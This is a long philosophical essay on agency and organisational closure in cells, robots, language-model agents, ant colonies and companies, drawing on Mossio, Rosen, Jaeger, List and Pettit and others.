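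The candle flame is harder to exclude. Hot gas rising from the flame draws cool air up the sides of the candle, which keeps a rim of solid wax around the molten pool. The rim in turn holds the molten wax that feeds the flame. If the steady pattern of rising gas counts as a constraint, it and the rim seem to maintain each other. The wick is also a constraint, since it guides the rising wax, but the flame slowly burns it instead of maintaining it.

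Montévil and Mossio's definition still excludes this pair, but only because it requires direct dependence. The wax held by the rim has to climb the wick, vaporise and burn before any gas rises, so the rising gas depends on the rim only indirectly. Montévil and Mossio suggest that complex organisms need each constraint to be closely controlled by others, but they say they haven't justified the requirement theoretically. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) acknowledge that systems which organise themselves as energy flows through them, such as flames, remain a controversial case.

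The bacterium satisfies the definition much more clearly. Its ribosomes assemble enzymes, its enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ribosomes and enzymes together. These parts depend on one another in many other ways too, so the classification doesn't depend on one disputable link. The bacterium still needs food and energy from outside, but this is compatible with closure, which applies to its constraints and not to the matter and energy that flow through it.

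### Functions and norms

Saying that the heart's function is to pump blood implies that pumping helps explain why hearts exist, and that a heart that doesn't pump is failing at something. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) aimed to account for both implications by looking at how an organism is organised now.

The most widely held theory instead bases a part's function on its history. On this theory, the function of hearts is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood and natural selection favouring the animals that had them. The theory also implies that if chemists built a bacterium from scratch, its parts would have no functions, however well they worked.

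Other theories consider only what a part does now, but they tend to count too many effects as functions. One says that a part has a function whenever it contributes to some larger capacity of a system, which would give functions to the small movements of air that make up a hurricane. Another counts any effect that tends to help a creature survive in its natural habitat, but almost any effect would help in some imaginable circumstance. The sound of a beating heart, for instance, could lead rescuers to someone under rubble.

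For Mossio and colleagues, a part of a closed system has a function if it helps maintain the system's organisation and that organisation produces the part. The heart pumps blood to the whole body, including the heart's own muscle, so pumping helps explain why this particular heart still exists. The sound of the heartbeat normally does not help explain this, so on their account making that sound is not a function of the heart.

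Corti (2022) explains in *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism* that, for defenders of the closure account, a part ought to perform its function because the self-maintaining system would otherwise collapse. This identifies which of its many effects a part ought to produce, but it still assumes, as Jonas did, that continuing to exist counts as success.

Fulda objects that the account makes failure all or nothing, whereas an animal can fail to catch an insect, or to lower its temperature slightly, and carry on living. Defenders could reply that failure comes in degrees. If the enzyme in the simple cell adds 90 fatty molecules a second instead of 100, the membrane will lose one per cent of its molecules in about 17 minutes, and biologists can measure this decline long before the cell falls apart. This reply works for failures that add up, but not for a cheetah's failure to catch one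 gazelle when she catches another an hour later, because the miss made no lasting difference to her organisation.

### From self-maintenance to agency

In *Biological Autonomy* (2015), Moreno and Mossio treat agency as the part of closure that deals with the outside world. Some constraints in a closed set act on the system's exchanges with its environment and thereby help maintain the whole set. A bacterium's flagellum is one such constraint. The cell builds the flagellum, which drives the cell towards food, and the food supplies what the cell needs to build more flagella. For Moreno and Mossio, the goal of such activity is to maintain the whole organisation.

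This requirement is weak. The simple cell's transporter meets it, because the cell maintains the transporter and the transporter controls what comes in, yet letting raw material through a membrane is no more obviously an action than sweating is.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of Barandiaran's co-authors, pointed out in 2005 that a system could produce itself and still be unable to cope with change, so that it would last only as long as its surroundings happened to suit it. He therefore added adaptivity, the capacity of a system to detect that it is approaching the limits of its viability (the conditions under which it can continue to exist) and to act to reverse the trend. If the simple cell had a molecular switch that opened more transporters whenever raw material ran short, it would regulate its own exchanges with the environment.

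Moreno and Mossio reserve the word "autonomous" for closed systems that also regulate their interactions adaptively, and they think all living organisms do so. Theorists disagree about whether closed systems without this regulation should count as agents. One reason to keep the distinction is that the two kinds of system may have appeared at different times in the origin of life.

*E. coli* has both kinds. It builds its flagella and receptors, and the receptors regulate its tumbling. But the chemical that attracts it without feeding it still raises a problem. In a dish that contains only this attractant and evenly spread food, the flagella use energy and bring in no extra food. They depend on the rest of the cell, but nothing in the cell depends on them, so they are not part of the closed set. This implies that they have no function there, although we would rather say that they have one and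 are failing to perform it. Mossio and colleagues define functions for classes of self-maintaining systems, so they could say that flagella have this function in *E. coli* generally. But the standard would then come partly from other bacteria, not only from the organisation of this one.

### Ecosystems and other larger systems

A system can have closure without being an agent. Bees carry pollen between flowers, and flowering plants make the nectar that keeps bees alive. If the bee population constrains where pollen goes and the plants constrain the bees' food supply, a meadow may be closed. Mossio and Bich accept that ecosystems and symbioses could realise closure and therefore have purposes, though they consider closure very unlikely outside biology. But a closed meadow still wouldn't be an agent unless some of its constraints also regulated its exchanges with its surroundings, and it has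 no obvious equivalent of a flagellum.

A bigger difficulty is what happens to the bee. If only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints is closed, and that set includes the flowers, the bee isn't a closed system herself. Since most organisms rely on others, Montévil and Mossio admit that this would make closure useless for identifying organisms. They offer three ways out:

- Some mutual dependence is only indirect. If some people in a group hunt and others cook, the group depends on the hunters only indirectly, because somebody has to cook the meat before anyone benefits. The people therefore don't form a single closed system.
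- Where two organisms do depend on each other directly, a biologist can count the dependences in a growing region of space. Suppose two symbiotic cells each contain 50 dependences and share two more. As the region expands, the count climbs quickly to 50, stays level across the gap between the cells, and then climbs again. The level stretch marks a boundary, though one that comes in degrees.
- The cells of an animal's body have their own closure within the body's. A single cell in the wall of a blood vessel makes no noticeable difference to the flow of blood, so it isn't a constraint on it. Only a large number of cells together can be one.

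### Organisms that don't preserve themselves

Mules and most worker ants leave no offspring, but they still meet the criterion because their bodies maintain themselves like those of other animals. Self-sacrifice is a problem for the criterion. A honey bee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a male antechinus dies as a result of mating. Even ordinary reproduction uses resources that a parent could have used to maintain itself.

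One reply is that the system being maintained is larger than the individual. A bee's sting helps to maintain its colony, and reproduction helps to maintain a form of organisation that parents pass on to their offspring. But then the colony or lineage has something at stake, even though the stinging and mating were done by an individual bee and an individual antechinus.

The other option is to stop requiring every action to serve self-maintenance. Closure would then determine which things can be agents, but not everything they aim at. This fits the antechinus better, and it also allows for a person who gives her life for a cause. However, closure would no longer supply the standard by which such actions succeed or fail, which was one of its main attractions.

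### Choosing the processes and the timescales

Something is a constraint only in relation to a process and a timescale. Montévil and Mossio accept that closure depends on which processes a biologist considers, and that she can describe them in more or less detail. But she can't find closure wherever she likes, because once she has chosen a process, whether something constrains it is a matter of fact. For example, the time blood takes to go round the body is a fact about the body, and so is whether the blood vessels keep their shape during that time.

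She has more freedom in how she groups constraints. Montévil and Mossio allow her to treat several constraints on a chain of processes as one, especially if they work on the same timescale. Hunting and cooking both take hours, so she could combine them into a single constraint called "providing meals". The group would then depend directly on this constraint. She would no longer face the obstacle to treating the hunters and cooks as one closed system, although nobody in the group had done anything differently.

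Whether a system counts as closed can depend on how we group its parts, but it doesn't always. A bacterium's parts are so interdependent that any reasonable grouping will probably leave it closed. The choice of grouping matters most for loosely connected systems, where people also disagree most about agency.

### Does constitution explain action?

Fulda doubts that closure explains what agents do, even if it correctly describes how organisms work. He compares Moreno and Mossio's account, which he calls constitutive because it defines agency by what an agent is made up of, with Walsh's, which he calls dynamical. When a cheetah turns left to follow a gazelle, we can explain her turn by her goal and circumstances. This explanation implies that she would have turned right if the gazelle had. Closure implies that she must eat to survive, but not which way she would turn. Fulda concludes that closure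 describes the wrong kind of dependence, because a means can be right for a goal without being necessary for survival.

On the dynamical account, an agent pursues its goals by selecting from a repertoire of responses according to what its surroundings offer. What they offer depends on the agent. Glucose, for example, is nourishing only to something that can metabolise it. The account applies to both a hunting amoeba and a cheetah because it doesn't specify how either works inside. But it defines "goal", "repertoire" and "what the surroundings offer" in terms of one another, and it draws no sharp line between agents and other things.

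To combine the two accounts, Fulda proposes that biologists first identify agency by its pattern of behaviour and then use closure to explain what makes that behaviour physically possible. He thinks agency is like viscosity, which physicists define by resistance to flowing, rather than like oxygen, which they define by the eight protons in its nucleus. Honey, milk and water all resist flowing to some degree, even though they consist of different molecules.

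If Fulda is right, calling something an agent reveals as little about its organisation as calling a liquid viscous reveals about its molecules. But he also denies that thermostats and guided missiles are agents, because their designers gave them their goals. A missile turns left when its target does, just as a cheetah chasing prey would, so he can't exclude the missile by its pattern of behaviour and has to consider where its goal came from. Closure lets a system have a goal that nobody gave it, so it seems to help determine which things are agents, as well as how they work.

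### What closure reveals about the inside

If we know that an opaque box contains a closed set of constraints, we can infer that it has at least two parts with different roles, that these parts wear out, and that each part's upkeep depends on another. We can also infer that matter and energy must flow through the box for repairs to happen, and predict that disabling one part for long enough would make others decay. None of this follows from knowing that the box senses and acts, that we can predict its behaviour from a goal, or that it adapts when its actions have new effects. A computer's components, for example, don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart, as Montévil and Mossio point out.

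An observer who knows that a system has closure still doesn't know how it decides what to do, or whether it decides anything. Closure doesn't distinguish a bacterium that steers by its receptors from one that steers by its metabolism, or either of them from one that drifts and absorbs whatever it meets. The observer also couldn't detect closure just by watching. A simple cell that uses an enzyme to make the fatty molecules for its membrane behaves the same way in a broth that supplies them ready-made. The observer would discover the difference only by disabling the enzyme and seeing whether the membrane survived.

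## Whether robots and programs can meet the organisational criterion

A robot with a flat battery stays intact, whereas an animal that stops feeding dies. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from such differences that "AI agents" are not agents and that people should call them algorithms.

### Acting on one's own behalf

The core of his argument has five steps:

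1. An agent acts on its own behalf, towards goals that come from within it.
2. The first of these goals is to go on existing, and a system has this goal only if it manufactures itself.
3. Algorithms don't manufacture themselves. People supply their instructions, data and objectives, and the machines they run on.
4. Algorithms therefore have no goals of their own.
5. An algorithm therefore acts on behalf of a person or organisation, or doesn't act at all.

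Jaeger uses "self-manufacture" to mean the closure of constraints found in living cells. He supports the third step by comparing how computers and cells read their instructions. The enzymes that read a cell's genes are products of genes, whereas a computer's program doesn't build the processor that reads it. These enzymes also have to fold into the right shape. The genetic code doesn't specify that shape, and the folding happens only in a chemical environment that the whole cell regulates. Putting a program in a robot doesn't remove the difference, because engineers still have to provide the sensors and motors. To remove it, a program would have to generate its own hardware. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates a truly general artificial intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

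Suppose that chemists build a bacterium from scratch and choose its genes so that it feeds on spilled oil. They have given it a goal, just as engineers give one to a vacuum cleaner. But the bacterium would manufacture itself from then on, so Jaeger would have to count it as an agent. A goal's outside origin therefore can't disqualify a system, and the argument depends on its second step, the claim that only self-manufacture makes a goal the system's own.

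### The problem of relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. Any situation has indefinitely many features that might matter, and a creature has to pick out the relevant ones before it can reason about what to do. A program could search for them, but only within a list of candidates, and whoever wrote the list has already judged what might be relevant. A second search to produce the list would need its own list, and so on. A rule can't pick out the relevant features by a shared property either, because no single property is common to them across all situations. They conclude that algorithms can imitate parts of how organisms identify what is relevant but can never capture all of it.

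Bacteria escape the regress without reasoning or a complete list of what might matter. They have receptors for only some chemicals, and Jaeger and colleagues attribute such evolved habits to trial and error over many generations. But training can also give a program settled habits of attention. If someone complains that a website feels slow, a language model will usually suggest checking the database before the colour of the buttons, even though nobody gave it a rule for this or a complete list of what might matter.

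Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a slow website doesn't matter to the model. They hold that a system has no reason to act unless it can perish, or at least suffer strain or damage. That may be right, but it repeats the second step of the earlier argument, so the regress gives no separate reason to exclude programs.

### Goals without a metabolism

Some philosophers think a system can be an agent without meeting the organisational criterion. Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons. Leonard Dung describes agency as having several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. On his account, a system can be strong in some and weak in others, and it doesn't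 have to be alive.

Consider how a delivery robot might learn to use a short cut. It expects a reward of 0.5 from the short cut, tries it and receives 1, so its estimate was too low by 0.5. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, its new estimate is

0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

and it becomes slightly more likely to go that way again. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model can't tell whether its output was successful unless it receives an external signal, but reinforcement learning still captures "an important aspect of normativity", because evaluation is part of the system's continuing interaction with its environment.

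The robot can be wrong about how much reward to expect, but not about whether the reward is worth having. If a faulty sensor rewarded it for blocking doorways, it would learn to block them, and it would be doing well by the only standard it has. If a dog learns to like antifreeze, which is sweet and poisonous, the needs of its body give it a second standard, by which the new taste is a mistake. This is the best reason I can construct for tying norms to metabolism, but it shows only that the dog has two standards. The dog can still succeed or fail at getting to the antifreeze, and that success or failure seems to be its own.

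Some defenders of the organisational view don't require metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, allow self-sustaining habits to set norms too. For example, a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper is trying to meet a standard that comes from being a philosopher rather than from her metabolism.

According to Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, many theories of agency generalise from how systems that everyone accepts as agents are organised. It is hard to know which features to generalise. All the undisputed agents have a metabolism, but they also all consist of cells, and few people would make that a requirement. Wong points out that engineers can design architectures with no biological precedent, so a machine may have some of the features that always occur together in organisms without having the others.

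### Whether closure is computable

Robert Rosen claimed to have proved that a system closed to efficient causation, meaning one that produces everything that drives its own processes, can't have a computable model. If he was right, no program could even represent the organisation of a cell correctly. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) report in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* that it is uncontroversial that organisms must make their own catalysts, but that Rosen's claim about computability has caused much argument, most of it mathematical.

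Rosen described a living system with three equations:

- B = f(A)
- f = Φ(B)
- Φ = B(f)

Here A is the incoming food and energy, and f is the metabolism, which turns A into B, the network of biochemical products. Φ repairs the metabolism by making f out of B. To avoid needing another function to make Φ, Rosen gave B a second role, as the function that makes Φ out of f. f, B and Φ are then each made by another of the three. He argued that trying to compute this circle leads to an infinite regress, and he counted a function as computable only if a machine computing it eventually halts.

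Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, solved the equations in lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a standard computer can compute. It allows the same expression to be a function in one place and an input or output in another, as Rosen's equations require. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

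f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

Let G be the operation that turns any x into ((x(A))(x))(x(A)). The equation then requires a fixed point of G, meaning an f that G leaves unchanged. For example, 2 is a fixed point of "halve it and add one". Lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any expression, so f = Y(G) is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it.

This solution is a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first. A computer that unwinds it may never stop, but the solution is still computable. A program that prints the digits of π never stops either, yet every digit it prints is correct.

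Rosen's defenders replied that closure is impredicative, meaning its definition refers to the collection being defined. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's equations define terms through one another, which is ordinary recursion, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. Two of those defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, later accepted that impredicative definitions can be computable. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, adds that Rosen's argument treats living systems as independent of time and material, which is awkward for theorists who cite it to support embodied views of mind.

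Mossio and colleagues say that the solution shows only that Rosen's equations have computable solutions, and that this one needn't resemble any real metabolism. They also think a full model of life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic processes in the cell that step-by-step computation can't reproduce faithfully. Jaeger and colleagues still rely on Rosen's conclusion, but closure, as his equations express it, would not stop a computer from modelling an organism.

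### Simulating closure and having it

A program doesn't have closure just because it computes it, and Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen about this. The working part of a computer is its processor, which its programs don't build. A simulation of a cell turns the cell's working parts into data for that processor to handle.

A computer can simulate the simple cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a transporter. If someone deletes the enzyme, the simulated membrane shrinks, but only because a line of code subtracts 100 molecules a second. The computer memory that records the membrane was not wearing out, and the simulated enzyme was not repairing that memory.

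Programs that repair one another might come closer to meeting the criterion. Suppose radiation slowly corrupts the memory of a computer that holds three programs in a ring, each of which checks the next and rewrites any damaged part. Both the damage and the repair are physical. A stored program directs electrical processes without being altered by them, so it can count as a constraint. Each program depends directly on one of the others and helps maintain another, which seems to satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure. The ring fails Rosen's definition, because the programs don't make the processor that does the rewriting. Whether software can have closure therefore depends on whether closure requires a system to produce all its working parts or only some that maintain one another.

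*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that computation exists only because an observer assigns it to a machine, so it can't give rise to norms of the machine's own. This objection is fair for the simulated cell, which is a cell only to someone who reads the data that way. It is weaker against the ring, because the repairs would keep the memory intact even if nobody interpreted the memory as containing programs.

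### Robots with something to maintain

In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated a robot with two light sensors, two motors and a small neural network. A neuron's connections changed only when its activity left a set range. He used artificial evolution to select networks that approached lights and also kept their neurons within range. Then he swapped the left and right sensors, much as psychologists had given people goggles that inverted their vision. The robot at first moved away from the lights. This pushed its neurons out of range, their connections changed, and eventually it approached lights again, although its network had not been selected for coping with swapped sensors.

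The robot regulated itself in a way that a thermostat with reversed wiring can't. But keeping its neurons within range helped it find lights only because Di Paolo had selected for both together. A different network might have kept its neurons within range by sitting still in the dark. Di Paolo also chose the range. A neuron that left it didn't decay, and the robot's activity didn't rebuild any of its parts, so the robot had adaptive regulation without self-production.

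Matthew Egbert has studied a simulated robot in which a pattern of behaviour maintains itself. As the robot senses and moves, a medium linking its sensors to its motors stores traces of what it does in each situation, which make the robot more likely to do the same in similar situations. A trace strengthens with repetition and weakens with disuse. Suppose a trace loses one unit of strength every second but gains ten for each second the robot spends near that situation. A habit that brings the robot back for six seconds in every minute will keep the trace steady, while one that brings it back for only five will gradually die out.

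Egbert judges such patterns by three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. He argues that some qualify as autonomous individuals and adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. He compares this adaptation with the two ways a bacterium can steer, using its receptors or its metabolism.

If he is right, the individual is the habit and not the robot. In a real machine, a habit of driving in circles could keep itself going until the motors burned out and both the robot and the habit stopped. Until then, the driving would count as success for the habit. The traces also fade only because the program makes them fade, as with the membrane of the simulated cell. So the model shows how a norm could arise without metabolism, but it's less clear that anything in the computer is really at risk.

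### Language models and the programs around them

Barandiaran, who helped formulate the three conditions, applies them to language models with Almendros. They conclude that a model fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't directly affect it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text that passes through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. The model fails the normativity condition because people chose the standard used in its training, and it doesn't risk falling apart if it answers badly.

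The assessment of interactional asymmetry is more mixed. A model by itself produces output only when prompted and retains nothing after its reply. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Agent programs give the model stored notes, along with plans, tools, self-checks and sometimes other models, so its earlier output affects its later input. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the model more of a source of the interaction, but not that it gives the model an identity or norms.

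Some of their evidence is now weak. They say that a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it, but they also note that developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which often correct themselves partway through an answer. Their better argument is that an uncorrected error does not harm the model.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) looks at the organisation of similar programs and reaches a more favourable view. Its main example is a set of characters in a simulated town called Smallville, who choose what to do by observing, reflecting and planning. The paper calls this kind of architecture "familiar from folk psychology". This is also a claim about internal organisation, but it concerns the parts that the standard account of action requires, such as beliefs and plans, rather than parts that keep one another in existence. Whether these programs meet an organisational criterion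 therefore depends on which kind of organisation it requires.

Recent writers who start from self-maintenance disagree about how much of it to require. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties agency to material self-production, and warns that the concept no longer distinguishes agents from other things if we ascribe agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state. *OpenLife* (2026) applies the tradition to language-model agents, and takes lifelike autonomy to mean that an agent's own activity contributes to its continued existence.

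Suppose a coding agent does paid work to rent the server that stores it, and the hosting company deletes it if it misses a payment. This agent seems to meet the definition in *OpenLife*. Jaeger could object that it only earns money and makes none of its own parts, unlike a hermit crab, which doesn't make its shell but does make the rest of its body. Still, the agent's dependence on work would be real, because it would need to pay the rent to keep existing, whatever its instructions were. An instruction to "stay running" doesn't create that kind of dependence, since a user could replace it with "delete yourself".

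### The three machines

The table separates the conditions that these machines fail as a matter of fact from those that depend on the disputed premise about norms.

| Condition | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces and maintains itself | no | no | no |
| Modulates its interaction with its surroundings | depends on how one models it | yes | partly |
| Has its own norm, if norms require self-maintenance | no | no | no |
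| Has its own norm, if learned goals are enough | no | only if it learns from its results | probably |

The first row is the least controversial, because people make and repair all three machines. Anyone who holds, as Jaeger does, that an agent must produce itself has to exclude them all. The only disputed premise is that agency requires self-production.

Someone who thinks learned goals are enough can call the coding agent an agent, since training has given it lasting tendencies to pursue some results and avoid others. But she must then drop the requirement that an agent produce itself. Replacing metabolism with habits, as Barandiaran and Almendros allow, wouldn't be enough, because the coding agent's tendencies are stored in fixed weights and would last just as long if it never acted on them.

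An engineer could easily store the vacuum cleaner's map in memory that goes blank when the battery runs out. The map would then guide the robot to its dock, and the current from the dock would preserve the map. The robot still wouldn't have closure, because the map would be a single constraint that helps to maintain itself, like the bed of a river.

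## Groups as agents

The organisational criterion is harder to apply to companies and ant colonies than to machines, because the members that maintain a group are also its parts. Philosophers who defend group agency usually begin instead by asking whether a group can have beliefs and goals.

### A robot that sets bottles upright

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Their definition of an agent, which Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes, has three parts:

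- it has states that represent how things are around it;
- it has states that motivate it, by specifying how things should be;
- it can process both kinds of state, and it acts when its surroundings don't match what it is motivated to bring about.

Their simplest example is a small robot on a table with bottles and glasses. The robot scans the table, and when it finds a bottle on its side, it rolls to the bottle and sets it upright, adjusting for the bottle's size and distance.

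The definition is functional, because a state counts as representing or motivating because of what it does in the system. A thermostat therefore seems to qualify too, since the bend of its metal strip stands for the current temperature and its dial setting for the target temperature. A company can qualify if its accounts and sales targets play these two roles and somebody acts when sales fall short. Andric (2014) reports in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?* that List and Pettit's examples include churches, commercial corporations and political parties.

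Philosophers who think groups can be agents don't count every collection of people as one. The philosopher John Searle describes people scattered around a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Saying that "they" wanted to stay dry only means that each of them did. Searle then imagines dancers who make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. The two scenes would look the same to an onlooker, but each dancer's run depends on a plan for the whole group.

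### Three directors and a bicycle

A group's beliefs are not always those of most of its members, so we cannot always find them by counting votes. Suppose a company's three directors, A, B and C, agree to launch a folding bicycle if and only if people will buy it (p) and the factory can build it by spring (q).

| Director | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
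| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent, but one majority accepts p, another accepts q, and a third rejects "p and q". A company that held all three views could order the parts and cancel the launch on the same day.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem. They showed that no voting rule for linked questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

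1. The rule works for any combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
2. Every member counts equally.
3. The group's view of a proposition depends only on the members' views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
4. The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, and never contradicts itself.

The case of the three directors shows why. By the second and third conditions, whether the company accepts a proposition can depend only on how many directors support it. Two directors support p, two support q, and two support "not both". If two supporters are enough, the company accepts all three propositions and contradicts itself. If two aren't enough, the fourth condition requires the company to accept the opposite propositions, "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which also contradict one another.

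A group that has to stay consistent must therefore give up one of the conditions. It could let the chair decide everything, but then members would no longer count equally. It could require unanimity, but then this company would have no view on any of the three propositions. List and Pettit prefer to relax the third condition. The directors could vote only on p and q and derive the launch decision from the results, or they could vote on everything, notice the contradiction and reconsider one of their votes.

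If the three directors vote only on the two requirements, p and q, the company launches the bicycle even though two of them think it shouldn't. If there were a third requirement and each director doubted a different one, the company would launch the bicycle even though all three opposed it.

If a company stays consistent on many linked questions even though its members disagree, either some of its decisions must constrain others, perhaps through minutes that the directors consult before each vote, or one person must be making the decisions. We can't tell which from the company's consistency alone.

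### Do only the members act?

When the company orders parts for the bicycle, a clerk sends the email. People carry out everything the company does, so one could object that calling the company an additional agent adds nothing. This seems right if the chair makes every decision, because "the company wants to launch" then only means that the chair does. Pettit himself thinks such a group agent is redundant.

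The objection is weaker when the directors vote on p and q. "The company has decided to launch" can't be shorthand for "most directors favour a launch", because most of them don't. We could still explain the decision by describing who voted for what and which rule they followed. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members. But the explanation has to include how the members' votes are combined, not only what each member thinks of the launch.

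Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, answers the claim that groups do nothing with an argument from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass. The relations between people can give a group powers that no member has alone, and the group still has those powers after we explain how they arise. Otherwise, hardly anything would have causal powers, since we can explain what almost any object does by the interactions of its parts. A queue, for example, gets people to wait their turn, which none of them could have done alone. The argument doesn't show that groups are agents, and Tomczyk admits that it is hard to see what goal a queue could have.

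### Colonies that choose more consistently than ants

The three directors are consistent individually but not together. In some experiments with *Temnothorax* ants, colonies chose consistently even though individual ants did not. These ants prefer to nest in dark cavities with small entrances. Suppose that nest A is darker and nest B has a smaller entrance, so neither is clearly better. An experimenter then adds a decoy with the same entrance as B but an even brighter interior. The decoy is plainly worse than B but not plainly worse than A, which can make B more attractive to an individual ant. A consistent chooser wouldn't change its preference between A and B because of an option it doesn't want.

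Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test in which 26 ant colonies split about equally between two nests and were unaffected by decoys. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) then compared colonies with isolated ants in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*. A decoy changed the isolated ants' preference between the two nests, but not that of whole colonies offered the same choice.

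The likely reason is that most ants in a colony see only one of the nests. A scout who finds a site leads other ants to it one at a time, waiting longer to start if the site is poor. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, they start carrying their nestmates there, which is faster than leading them, and the colony usually chooses that site. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a model in which each ant accepts or rejects the nest she finds can reproduce the colony's choices.

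Suppose that scouts accept nest A with probability 0.6, nest B with probability 0.4 and the decoy with probability 0.1. If 300 scouts divide evenly between A and B, 90 will accept A and 60 will accept B. If they divide evenly between all three nests, 60 will accept A, 40 will accept B and 10 will accept the decoy. With or without the decoy, A has three supporters for every two that B has. An isolated ant has to visit the nests herself, so she can be misled by comparing them.

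In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that single ants did better than colonies when the task was easy. Some decentralised systems are also susceptible to decoys. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes slime moulds whose preferences between foods change when another food is available, and says only that *Temnothorax* colonies are immune "in some situations".

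In these experiments, the colony fits the economists' definition of a rational agent better than the isolated ant does. But we can infer little about how the colony works from its consistency. A company that votes on p and q is consistent because its decisions depend on one another, whereas the colony is consistent because each scout judges a nest without comparing it with the others.

The colony can also meet List and Pettit's conditions if we allow its states to be spread over many ants. More ants tend to gather at better sites, so the number of ants at a site can represent its quality. The colony's preference for darkness exists only in how readily individual ants accept a nest.

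### Insect groups and closure

Biologists sometimes say that a colony has a personality if it differs consistently from other colonies over repeated tests. Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, object that this would give a personality to the Homeostat, an electronic device that returns to a stable state after a disturbance. Two Homeostats with slightly different settings would recover at consistently different speeds. They therefore adapt three stricter requirements from Moreno and Mossio's account of autonomy:

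- closure: the group contains at least two collective structures, such as foraging trails, that depend on each other;
- decoupling: the group's processing of information has a pace of its own, distinct from that of the interactions between individuals;
- regulation: a further collective structure intervenes when the decision process is going wrong.

None of the seven cases Japyassú and his colleagues consider meets the last of their three requirements, so none meets all three. Nest choice in *Temnothorax* ants, the example of collective rationality, meets none of them. Rival groups of recruits grow side by side with little effect on each other, and Japyassú and his colleagues compare a single ant trail to a candle flame. They think honeybees choosing a nest do have closure, because bees that favour one site give "stop" signals to bees dancing for another. Their table also lists Pharaoh's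 ants as having closure and decoupling when choosing between trails, although their discussion describes those trails as barely interacting.

Honeybee nest choice is a doubtful example of closure. Closure requires constraints to maintain one another, but the stop signals suppress the rival group, and neither group needs the other to continue. A better example from the same paper is the division of labour between bees that collect nectar and bees that process it in the hive. The collectors would have to stop if nobody took their nectar, and the processors would have nothing to do if nobody collected it.

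A colony could be an agent even if its way of choosing a nest lacks closure. A bacterium's receptors don't maintain themselves either, since the whole cell maintains them. Ant workers repair the nest and feed the larvae, and the nest protects the larvae while they grow into the next workers. If the nest and the workforce are both constraints, each directly helps to maintain the other. The colony also regulates its exchanges with its surroundings by redirecting foragers when food runs out, and many insect colonies pass Bourrat and Barron's relocation test. There is therefore good reason to think that a colony as a whole meets the organisational criterion.

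### Whether a company maintains itself

Tomczyk argues that groups of people can satisfy individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, although a group isn't itself alive. The systems theorist John Mingers had raised the difficulty that a company doesn't make its own employees the way a cell makes its own enzymes, and that employees can leave or work for two companies at once.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. Communications produce more communications, as when an order leads to an invoice, the invoice to a payment and the payment to a receipt. For Luhmann, communication happens only when someone understands the message, so an unopened invoice isn't a communication. Mingers replied that Luhmann hadn't adequately explained how communications arise from interactions between people.

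The closure account offers an easier answer, because a closed system must maintain its constraints but need not make its own material. In a company, the constraints could be posts and procedures. The recruitment department fills vacancies in the payroll department, and the payroll department pays the recruiters, who would otherwise leave. Employees come and go while the posts remain, just as a cell's membrane remains while its molecules are replaced. A large company could plausibly have this kind of closure. A shell company with only a bank account and a registered address does not, though the law treats both as companies.

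It is harder to say whether the company has a standard of its own. Tomczyk thinks that a group's norms come from within it, because they form in the same process that produces the group. But suppose investors set up a company to make one film and close it afterward. The company has failed if its standard is to keep itself going, but it has succeeded if its standard is the purpose in its founding documents. The second answer seems right, and the standard behind it doesn't come from the company's self-maintenance.

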